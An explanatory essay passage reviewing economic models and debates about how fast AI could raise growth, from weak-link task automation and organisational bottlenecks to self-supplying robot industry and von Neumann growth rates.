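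The estimates have also changed from one version to the next. In January, the gap was at least 5 points, and freezing automation removed essentially all productivity growth. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar by the two economists, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. A month later, the estimate was 87 percent. Different definitions may explain some of this, but the general finding that automation has mattered a lot looks more solid than any particular percentage.

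### Two simulated futures

For the forecasts, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. The same automation speeds up both ordinary production and research, though AI research might run into other shortages.

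In one of the two sets of numbers used to run the model, AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950. Growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Most people would probably not notice such a gradual acceleration, at least not from one year to the next.

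In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model has left something out. Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources, which AI can't create. Still, an economy growing at 10 percent and speeding up would be radically different from today's long before it reached such limits.

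The dates in the computer scenario shouldn't be taken too literally, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice what the US economy has achieved. But it does show that even when machines everywhere improve at the pace of computers, the growth explosion takes around forty years, because the last weak links take that long to automate.

Later figures are slightly higher. In slides from May 2026, Jones put income in 2060 at 15 percent above the constant-growth path if history continues. January's estimate was 19 percent, so the revisions for this scenario have been modest, with estimates ranging from 13 to 19 percent across these versions. In the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law everywhere" after the long-running trend in computer chips, growth reached 13 percent by 2040, the figure Bayesian Investor considers too low. The blogger reports that the mid-2026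 version used an elasticity of 0.2.

### The long run

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities. Machines may eventually do everything, in which case growth explodes. A few tasks may always need people, in which case growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks (0.5 percent a year in the simulations). Or the share of tasks that need people may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If historical trends continue, then for the next 75 years it will be almost impossible to tell from growth figures which path the economy is on.

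When the human share shrinks without vanishing, the outcome depends on how strongly output, ideas and automation feed back on one another, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number called Φ (phi). Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. In their cautious scenario, in which history continues, they put Φ at 0.95. Growth then rises very slowly towards 19 percent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles every four years.

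That 0.95 is close to one, the threshold above which growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for Φ: add 0.5 to 1.43 times the annual automation rate, then divide by 3. Their automation rate of 1.7 percent gives 0.98, while 1.8 percent gives 1.02, which is enough for growth to explode. Nobody can measure the rate of automation since 1950 to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the January draft put the economy above the threshold. The model is much more useful for projecting the next few decades, where modest changes in the numbers don't alter the results much, than for deciding whether growth has a ceiling.

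A permanent weak link would not necessarily mean a low ceiling, either. Suppose tasks that make up 95 percent of all costs become unlimited and the other 5 percent never improve. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold if the freed resources stay idle, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their calculation. If the freed people and equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise about 72-fold, equal to more than two centuries of growth at 2 percent. Even with σ at zero, where one task can't make up for another at all, full redeployment would raise output 20-fold, because the remaining tasks would have twenty times the resources they have now. Perfect redeployment is unrealistic, since sewing machines are no use in a kindergarten, but the ceiling depends at least as much on how well people and equipment can move as on σ.

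### A slower acceleration

Critics sometimes treat the weak-link model as a claim that AI won't change much. Its inventors don't see it that way. Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, and Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal article, says that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if automation eventually removes almost every weak link. In his talks he points out that it has taken more than twenty years to get from the self-driving car race of 2005 to today's robotaxis, and that a change can be enormous even if it takes thirty years instead of five. (The translation also carries a disclosure: Anthropic approached Jones after he had finished the article, and he has worked there, on leave from Stanford, since the end of June 2026.)

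Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Growth requires improving nearly all the links in a chain, but an attacker has to break only one. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The economists Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion about timing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They do not argue about 2080 or 2100. For the nearer period, they suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would be at least double the usual rate. By contrast, Dario Amodei, whom they quote, has suggested that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year.

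Much of this disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the remaining jobs. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some of them for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030, and therefore expects AI to outperform people by then at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blogger argues that Jones and Tonetti's own model should produce explosive growth if it used that date.

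## The case that firms and institutions must be reorganised first

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than the worker, and nothing else about the firm has to change. In practice, a hospital that bought a flawless diagnostic system would still have to settle who signs the diagnosis, who pays if something goes wrong, and what the doctors do with the time they save. Some writers think redesigning work, contracts, law and trust will take up most of the time between the arrival of capable AI and a changed economy. On their view, Bayesian Investor's forecast for robots in 2030 could be right even if its forecast for growth is off by decades.

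The best-known case that firms and institutions must be reorganised first is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The title has misled people, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to matter as much as those did, but they expect this to take decades.

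### Stages with different speeds

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion comes last and often requires organisations, laws and habits to change. Narayanan's slides on the paper use programming as the example. Language models came first, then code editors that use them, then individuals making simple apps for themselves. Software tailored to each user would come last.

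Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention mainly shortens the first stage. Likewise, faster thinking in a laboratory project doesn't shorten the experiments. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Safety can slow innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the cars further. That loop took more than two decades because each round put cars on real roads, and companies could expand only as far as was safe.

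Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier will rush an order or which rule everyone ignores. An AI can't learn this by reading, so it may have to learn on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and trade secrets limit how much it can carry from one firm to the next. Where they don't, AI has an advantage over people, because every copy of a model can use what one copy has learned. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should allow such experiments to increase rapidly.

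A more ordinary reason for slow adoption is that people have to change how they work, even when a company can release a product to a billion devices in a day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. The example supports their claim that people change their habits slowly, but it also shows that a delay can end quickly once a product no longer requires them to.

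Institutions are harder to work around. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. One airport can't switch to a new system alone if every aircraft that lands there uses the old one. Economists would call this technical interrelatedness, made harder here because the parts belong to different owners.

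### The 2026 sequel

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which the 2025 guide had treated as nearly irrelevant and distant.

These concessions weaken the argument less than they appear to, because the 2025 essay already accepted that capabilities would probably increase indefinitely, and the delays it described come mostly after invention. Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capabilities will.

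Kapoor and colleagues have become more openly reformist about the delays, however. They chart people's views by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that come after it. One corner is for those who expect superintelligence to sweep every obstacle aside. The opposite corner is for those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner that takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. When someone points out that clinical trials, not drug discovery, are the bottleneck in medicine, they regard this as "only the *starting point* of analysis". They want to know what prevents computer simulation from replacing some of the testing, and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human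 drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

But if people can choose to remove some of these delays, the forecast of "decades" depends partly on politics. A government that wanted faster change, or feared falling behind a rival, could shorten the delays caused by its own rules, though it could do little about the years it takes for fractures to occur in a trial.

### When changing one department doesn't pay

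AI may bring no profit at first, even for a manager who is free to change anything. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) shows why with a model of a firm that makes two linked decisions.

One of their examples is Stitch Fix, a company that chooses clothes for its customers and posts them. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, one department chooses an item for each customer and another gets the stock ready. Without AI, the first department sends everyone the bestseller, which suits 60 percent of customers. The firm earns $100 from each of these customers and nothing from the rest, who send their items back, so it earns $60 per customer on average.

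Now the first department gets an AI that always correctly predicts what each customer wants, while the second department keeps preparing bestsellers. Nothing changes for the 60 percent of customers who want the bestseller. For the other 40 percent, the AI picks the right item but the warehouse doesn't have it ready, so the firm still earns $60.

Suppose the departments also set up a system that tells the warehouse whenever a customer needs something else, at $5 a message. The firm sends a message for 40 percent of customers, at an average cost of $2 per customer, and every customer gets the right item. The firm now earns an average of $98 per customer.

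| Earnings per customer | Warehouse works as before | Warehouse acts on messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bestseller for everyone | $60 | $60 |
| AI chooses each item | $60 | $98 |

Let ρ (rho) be the chance that the standard choice is right, β (beta) the value of getting both decisions right, and c the cost of a message. The firm earns ρβ without AI or with AI in only one department, and β − (1−ρ)c if both departments change. The message system is also worthless without AI, because there is nothing to report when everyone gets the bestseller, so the two changes are complements.

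If the AI costs $10 per customer, a firm that tries it only in the first department will see its earnings fall to $50, and its managers could reasonably conclude that the technology doesn't work. Similar interdependence slowed the automation of telephone switching at AT&T. AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies* explains that nearly every other activity at the company was linked to the work of its operators.

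Better predictions can even reduce a firm's earnings. Suppose customers will accept a second-best item as long as it arrives promptly. The firm earns $20 for choosing the right item and another $40 if the chosen item is in stock, whether or not it is the right one. Sending everyone the bestseller earns an average of $52, since the choice is right 60 percent of the time and the item is always in stock. Following the AI earns an average of $44, since the choice is always right but the item is in stock only 60 percent of the time. The firm would do better to ignore the AI until its warehouse can stock the AI's choices more reliably.

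Agrawal and colleagues call a firm modular if each decision has some value even when the other goes wrong. The economist Timothy Bresnahan expected AI to spread first through modular firms, because they can change one part without disturbing the rest. Amazon, for instance, could improve its recommendations without rebuilding its warehouses. In the model, however, the largest gains go to tightly linked firms that change both parts. With messages, the modular firm earns $58 and the tightly linked one earns $98. The firms that can install AI most easily may therefore not be the ones that eventually gain the most from it.

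The model includes the cost of coordination but not the time needed to set up the message system, which could be a week or ten years. Agrawal and colleagues say that a firm may have to build a new structure "from the ground up" and that this takes time, but they base this on the history of earlier technologies, not on their equations. One of their assumptions suggests faster change, because an AI's prediction is already in a computer and so is much easier to pass to another department than a human buyer's hunch.

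### The productivity J-curve

Firms also have to pay for reorganisation before they see a return. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies such as AI need large complementary investments, many of which are intangible. A firm may spend years retraining staff and rewriting procedures, but national statistics record little of this investment. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, in a J shape.

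Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign the business around AI. In the third year the ten go back to making goods, and all 100 workers are 8 percent more productive than at the start.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods made | Measured productivity growth | Growth if redesign counts as output |
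|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 108 | +20% | +8% |

The statistics count all 100 people as workers throughout, but only the goods as output. In the first year, productivity seems to fall by 10 percent, although the ten missing workers are building something useful. In the third year it seems to rise by 20 percent, but 12 points of that come from those workers returning to their old jobs. Even the remaining 8 percent slightly overstates the gain, because the firm put 20 units' worth of work into the redesign. If it could have earned 10 percent a year on ordinary equipment instead, two of the eight extra units are a normal return on investment.

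Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the United States, where firms had apparently made large investments that official statistics missed. After they adjusted for such investment connected with computer hardware and software, their estimate of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

For a whole country the dip should be shallower than for one firm, because firms reorganise at different times. If a tenth of all firms are in their redesign years and each resembles the one above, national productivity is only 1 percent lower, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a mild recession. This makes the theory difficult to test early on, because weak productivity figures could mean either that firms are investing in AI or that the investment isn't worth much. It would become clear which only when productivity later rose or failed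 to rise. The J-curve can explain why the gains from AI arrive late, but it gives no reason to expect them to be small in the end.

### The drop-in worker

The main reply is that this reorganisation is necessary only because AI has been so unlike an employee. Firms regularly hire people without reorganising. A new employee reads the documents, asks colleagues for help, makes some mistakes and fits in.

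Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit who had started five minutes earlier. He thought it already had the raw ability to do a good part of many people's jobs, but it hadn't read the company's files or talked to anyone there. It also couldn't work on one problem for weeks or use a computer as a person does. He expected developers to fix all three problems, perhaps by 2027, and produce a "drop-in remote worker" that could join video calls, message its colleagues, use the same software as they do, and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

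His forecast about timing follows from this. The weaker models that come before the drop-in worker take a lot of tedious effort to fit into a business. That effort might take longer than building the better model, so many firms would still be integrating the old systems when the new one arrived and needed hardly any integration. The economic value of AI would then jump instead of climbing steadily.

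If Aschenbrenner is right, slow adoption today is weak evidence of how fast adoption will be later. Slow adoption might even be sensible. The firm in the J-curve example gives up 20 units of output to gain 8 a year, so it needs two and a half years after the redesign to recover the loss. A manager who expects a drop-in worker to make the redesign obsolete within three years should wait.

Drop-in AI workers would also ease the problem in the clothing firm. They could take over the jobs in both departments and message each other as people do, so the firm would not have to commission a special system to connect them.

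*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Electric motors could not reorganise the factories that used them. If AI can reorganise the organisations that use it, its effects in the early years could be a poor guide to its later effects.

Still, an AI differs from a new employee in some ways. A nurse or engineer can hold a licence, sign a document and lose the right to practise, but the law would have to change before an AI could, however well it did the work. Employers also trust recruits partly because different people make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, so a cautious firm would want new checks before putting them in charge of anything important.

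A firm can also gain only so much by putting AI workers into an unchanged structure. If an insurance company replaced every claims handler with an AI worker, it would have lower costs and quicker handlers, but a claim would still pass through the same six approvals and wait for the same medical report. Removing unnecessary approvals would itself require reorganisation. Drop-in AI workers could therefore bring the first gains much sooner, but some of the larger ones would have to wait until the firm reorganised.

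### New firms instead of old ones

An economy can also reorganise even if its existing firms don't. New companies can start with the right structure and take the old ones' customers, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction.

Suppose a newcomer enters the clothing business with AI and the message system from its first day. It earns $88 per customer after paying $10 for the AI, compared with the old firm's $60. It could charge each customer $20 less and still earn more than the old firm. It also skips the stage in which AI in one department loses money, and it doesn't have to persuade a warehouse manager to give up a system that has worked for twenty years.

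If a newcomer starts with 1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year, it will have 64 percent after six years. If it doubles every six months, it will reach that share in three. Such growth is plausible for a business that sells software or advice, which can serve more customers by renting more computers. A new airline or hospital needs buildings, equipment, insurance and permission to operate, and its customers may also have to reorganise before they can switch. So far, the case that firms built around AI will rapidly replace established ones rests mostly on incentives, not on a record of it happening.

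Some of the slowest institutions, such as courts and drug regulators, have no competitors, because nobody can set up a faster rival. A country with better institutions might outgrow one with worse institutions, but that takes much longer than one shop undercutting another. Competition therefore replaces slow firms more easily than slow rules, and new firms have to obey the same rules as old ones.

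### The agents of 2026

By 2026, some users thought the drop-in worker had arrived. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler was 85 percent sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that people can install and treat like a knowledge worker, met the best definition of artificial general intelligence. He had always expected the breakthrough to come from a product rather than a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this in support of their view, since they have long stressed the gap between models and products. Aschenbrenner's side could answer that a single supplier had closed that gap for many firms at once. However, the post is one enthusiast's impression and does not measure what any firm gained.

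Kapoor and colleagues offer evidence that is closer to a test. They agree that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

That counts against the idea that agents can already replace researchers. It is weaker evidence about office work in general, because very few jobs require a publishable paper. An agent that can carry a project through to a finished paper, even a bad one, has also gone a long way towards two of the abilities that Aschenbrenner found missing in 2024: using a computer and sticking with a long task. It is still unclear whether such an agent can fit in at a particular company. Testing this would require placing agents in ordinary jobs for several months, giving the same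 jobs to new human recruits, and comparing the work done and the amount of redesign each required.

AI developers have been sending their own engineers to customers, which both sides can cite as evidence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites OpenAI staff who worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised recommendations for pesticide use. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that developers accept they have to do the hard work of adoption. Aschenbrenner also expected weaker models to need a lot of this work, but if the drop-in forecast is right, a typical customer should need less and less of the engineers' time as models improve.

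Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is convincing for licences, liability and shared infrastructure, where other people have to agree to a change, but less so for work inside a firm. A capable agent could learn unwritten rules by watching people for a month, write the software that connects two departments, and draft the new contracts. The remaining delay would be the time people take to decide whether they want the change, which could be an afternoon in a small company or twenty years in air traffic control.

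## The case that automated industry could supply itself

An industry that made its own machines, parts and electricity would need the cooperation of far fewer outsiders. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 debate with Hanson that it could also grow in a way that a firm with suppliers can't. A firm's improvements can build on one another only in work that it does itself, so its gains compound more when it makes more of its own inputs. Engelbart's team, for example, could use its software to write better software, but other people supplied its chips and electricity, and the better software would not make those chips faster or that electricity cheaper.

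Yudkowsky's example was nanotechnology. A molecular factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself might not need parts suppliers or power companies. He guessed that someone in 1950 who received a modern computer couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. But someone who received a molecular factory and a library of designs might be able to, since the factory could build more factories.

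Yudkowsky was less sure that a single group would pull ahead in this way. A factory that makes 99 percent of itself may still need "one last expensive computer chip". If several countries approached full self-sufficiency at about the same time, none of them might gain a sudden advantage. He also expected design and debugging to remain hard after manufacturing became easy. His main claim was that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chains and research, because a small lead then grows faster.

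He thought AI would make this worse, partly because it might be hard for AI systems with different internal designs to trade improvements, and harder still for people to apply those improvements to their own brains. The first barrier has turned out lower than he expected in at least one respect, since AI systems from rival companies can read and write the same languages and computer code. The second barrier has not fallen. Even if trade kept the AI systems level with each other, as Hanson's argument suggests, they could still advance faster than people.

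### A closed loop of machines

In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast a self-supplying economy can grow. Nothing enters the economy in his model from outside, so it must already have produced every good it uses (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012, *Von Neumann's growth model*).

The simplest case has one kind of machine, which makes more of itself. Suppose machines worth $100 turn out $80 of goods a year. Production uses up $20 of this as materials, and another $10 replaces machines that have worn out. That leaves $50, and if the owners reinvest all of it, the stock of machines grows by half every year and doubles in about 1.7 years. In general:

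maximum growth rate = (1 − a − d) / k

Here a is the fraction of output that production uses up as materials, d is the fraction that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the machines needed for each dollar of annual output. In the example, a is 0.25, d is 0.125 and k is 1.25, which gives a growth rate of 50 percent. The formula has no term for workers. In today's economy, a factory owner who reinvested on this scale would soon have no one to run the new machines.

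An economy with many goods has to expand its supply of all of them together. Von Neumann's general version looks for the largest growth factor, ρ (rho), that satisfies:

(A − ρB)s ≥ 0

The list s gives the scale at which the economy runs each production process. A records each process's outputs, and B records its inputs. The condition requires the economy's output of every good to be at least ρ times the amount used. In the one-machine example, ρ is 1.5. If steel is scarce, the economy can run more steel mills. A shortage therefore limits long-run growth only when no mix of processes can supply the missing good fast enough.

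Now suppose each machine needs one chip that the machine sector can't make. Outside suppliers provide 50 chips in the first year and 3 percent more each year after that. The chips outlast the machines, so the owners can move them into replacement machines. Both sectors below start with 100 machines.

| Year | Sector that makes everything | Sector that buys chips | Growth that year with bought chips |
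|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 2 | 225 | 202 | 34% |
| 5 | 759 | 365 | 18% |
| 10 | 5,767 | 673 | 11% |
| 20 | about 333,000 | 1,444 | 6% |

Growth keeps falling until it reaches 3 percent, the rate at which the chip supply grows. Making the chips cheaper or producing the other parts faster would not help. If production used up the outside part, as it uses up a chemical, growth would drop to 3 percent as soon as the part ran short.

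But the shortage may not come for a long time. The sector in the table needs every available chip from the first year. A sector that at first needed only a thousandth of the world's chips, and could outbid other buyers, would grow at 50 percent a year for about eighteen years before it needed them all. If it learned to make chips in the meantime, it would never run short. Being 99 percent self-sufficient could therefore make an enormous difference for a couple of decades, even though it doesn't raise the long-run growth rate.

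The same reasoning applies to groups of industries. Szyld (1985), in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, relates the growth rate of a whole economy to the rates its groups of industries would have in isolation. A group that doesn't need the others can grow at its own rate. This is an important reply to the weak-link argument because machines that make machines don't need hairdressers, so hairdressing doesn't hold them back as it does the shoe economy.

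*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, argues against forecasts that treat every unautomated job as a limit on everything else. Factories can produce ten times as much without ten times as many lawsuits or medical appointments. A core of automated mines and factories could grow on its own, limited by raw materials, the speed of its machines and any inputs it still had to buy, such as semiconductors.

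One commenter replied that almost every product is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. The commenter concluded that a self-sufficient core would have to be at least as big as a large country's economy, and that weak links inside it would limit it. The post's author agreed that the core would be very big, though much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. The commenter is probably right about size, and Sandberg's guess in 1998 was similar. But a core that big wouldn't necessarily be limited by weak links, because machines inside it could make more steel and concrete. A weak link would limit the core only if it were something machines couldn't do or make.

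### From human hands to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar describe how automated industry might come to supply itself. They expect three stages: first AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. This would begin after AI had automated most mental work, because data about physical work is expensive to collect and because a company can copy software at once but needs years to build millions of robots.

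In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they did and advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Rise in physical output |
|---|---|
| Each worker produces more | about 2 times |
| Firms organise work better | about 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 times |
| Together | about 10 times |

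The exact product is 12, but none of the factors is precise. Studies of individual firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The forum version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that the tenfold rise could happen within a few years.

That looks too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better equipment, a better location or a product that sells for more, and an AI manager can't give those to everyone. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller numbers in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. A manufacturing plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close roughly a third of the gap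 between strong and weak plants. Existing machines also limit output. A factory that runs 60 hours a week can't triple its output by running all 168 hours unless its machines also run faster.

The second stage, though, depends on how fast automated factories could build more factories, so the tenfold figure isn't essential to the rest of the argument. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that speed in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

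Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce each year with what the factories are worth. The value American manufacturers add each year is a little under half the value of their buildings and machines, so they would take about two years to make an equal amount of new capital. Human labour now accounts for roughly half the cost, but an automated factory could run day and night, which should more than make up for this. Better management might shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take about a year or less.

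The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would take longer than that to double, because doubling it in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for factory construction raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheaper cognitive labour lowers it to about one year.

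They rightly put less weight on this second estimate. It values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. Also, digging $240,000 worth of ditches doesn't produce the motors and steel for another robot. The question is how much equipment of every kind the economy needs to make more equipment of every kind, and national accounts contain data on that.

### The machine economy in the national accounts

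*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 398 industries. Binder adds official figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. In the basic equation, each industry's output must cover the materials other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital in proportion to growth. This extends the one-machine formula to hundreds of products. Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods.

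The fastest-growing mixture of industries differs greatly from the American economy. Machinery rises from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, construction from 5 percent to almost 20, and basic metals from less than 1 percent to nearly 7. Consumer goods and most services drop out. The work of waiters, doctors and babysitters doesn't have to be automated, because it isn't used to make machines such as lathes.

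Binder also broke the remaining jobs down into tasks. More than half of the work either disappears or is work a remote worker could do, such as record-keeping and coordination. Driving cranes, trucks and similar machines makes up 6 percent, and reading instruments or inspecting parts another 8 percent. The last third needs movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work is done in factories, where engineers can redesign the product or the assembly line to suit a robot.

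The doubling times below come from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds a complication to the one above it.

| What the calculation includes | Years to double, plants run as they do now | Years to double, plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
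| Building and installing take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Owners also consume some of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the result, because most of the time goes into reproducing the mines, power stations, buildings and machine tools. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one computer server can replace more than a hundred workers. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, and plants ran day and night, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5. Binder also did a similar calculation for sixteen countries, including the United States. Their average doubling time with free labour is 1.3 years, and Germany's is the slowest at 1.8.

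Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, measures physical output, while Jones and Tonetti forecast income. This is partly why Binder's result doesn't directly contradict their forecasts. Binder doesn't convert output into GDP because prices would change beyond recognition. If steel became almost free and people spent most of their money on human nurses and musicians, national income might grow modestly while steel production doubled every year. Steel production would matter more than national income for a question such as who could build the most drones.

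### The first doubling from today's economy

These doubling times are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the actual American economy, which has many houses, shops and hospitals but relatively few machine-tool factories. Binder's model determines what to build at each moment while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level.

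Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take much longer. They already make up a large part of the economy, leaving less to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. If owners save half of all output and new capital takes six months to enter use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With a savings rate of 30 percent and a one-year delay, the first doubling still takes less than seven years.

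Demolishing unneeded buildings for parts speeds this up by a few months at most. People still want most existing capital, and an apartment block contains little that would help build a steel mill.

In this model, a slow start comes from the existing economy's mix of industries and doesn't affect the later growth rate. Binder shows this with a simpler calculation, in which investors divert part of today's output into a separate automated sector. Diverting 13 percent of GDP, about the share that already goes into physical capital, doubles total output in around five years, while diverting 0.1 percent takes about twelve. A country that diverted little would therefore take longer to double its output, but its automated sector would eventually grow as fast as any other country's.

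All these calculations measure time from the point when machines can do all the necessary work and investors know it. They exclude the earlier years, when firms are still working out which robots to build and whether to trust them.

### How much faster it could become

If technology stayed fixed, the number of robots would keep doubling at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase, because products usually get cheaper as an industry makes more of them. If robots and the machines that make them become half as expensive, the same output buys twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Judging by other industries, they think costs would halve after one to five doublings of the robot population. They cite an estimate of three doublings for the economy as a whole.

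Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots as at the start, and the next doubling would take about six weeks. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year, so something would have to stop the pattern before then.

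The link between production and cost is also less certain than this suggests. Production and research have usually grown together, so research may have caused some of the savings that accompanied higher production. If so, costs would fall more slowly in a robot boom where production grew much faster than research.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that control fairly complicated behaviour. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. However, rats are a poor model for an industry that supplies itself, because they eat grain that plants have already built from air, water and sunlight. Algae come closer to supplying themselves and can double in a couple of hours, but according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial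 Explosion*, they can't generate electricity or move energy across a continent.

Binder first considers how existing methods could speed up growth. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save on expensive workers. If robot labour were cheap, some older methods would allow faster growth. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less capital per ton of steel. Binder estimates that automated industry would have a doubling time of four to eight months if it had no offices for human staff and used cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

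Delays matter more at these speeds. If machines could reproduce at a rate r with no delay, and each new machine takes L years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g × e^(gL) = r

In this formula r and g are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 1 means growing about 2.7-fold in a year. With r at 2 and a delay of six months, g is about 1.1 and the economy doubles roughly every seven months. Making the machines twice as productive raises r to 4 but g only to about 1.7, so the economy doubles every five months. Further improvements in the machines help less and less unless the delay also shrinks.

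To find out how much better technology could help, Binder looked at how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own output to reproduce itself. This payback time limits the whole economy:

maximum growth rate ≤ 1 / payback time

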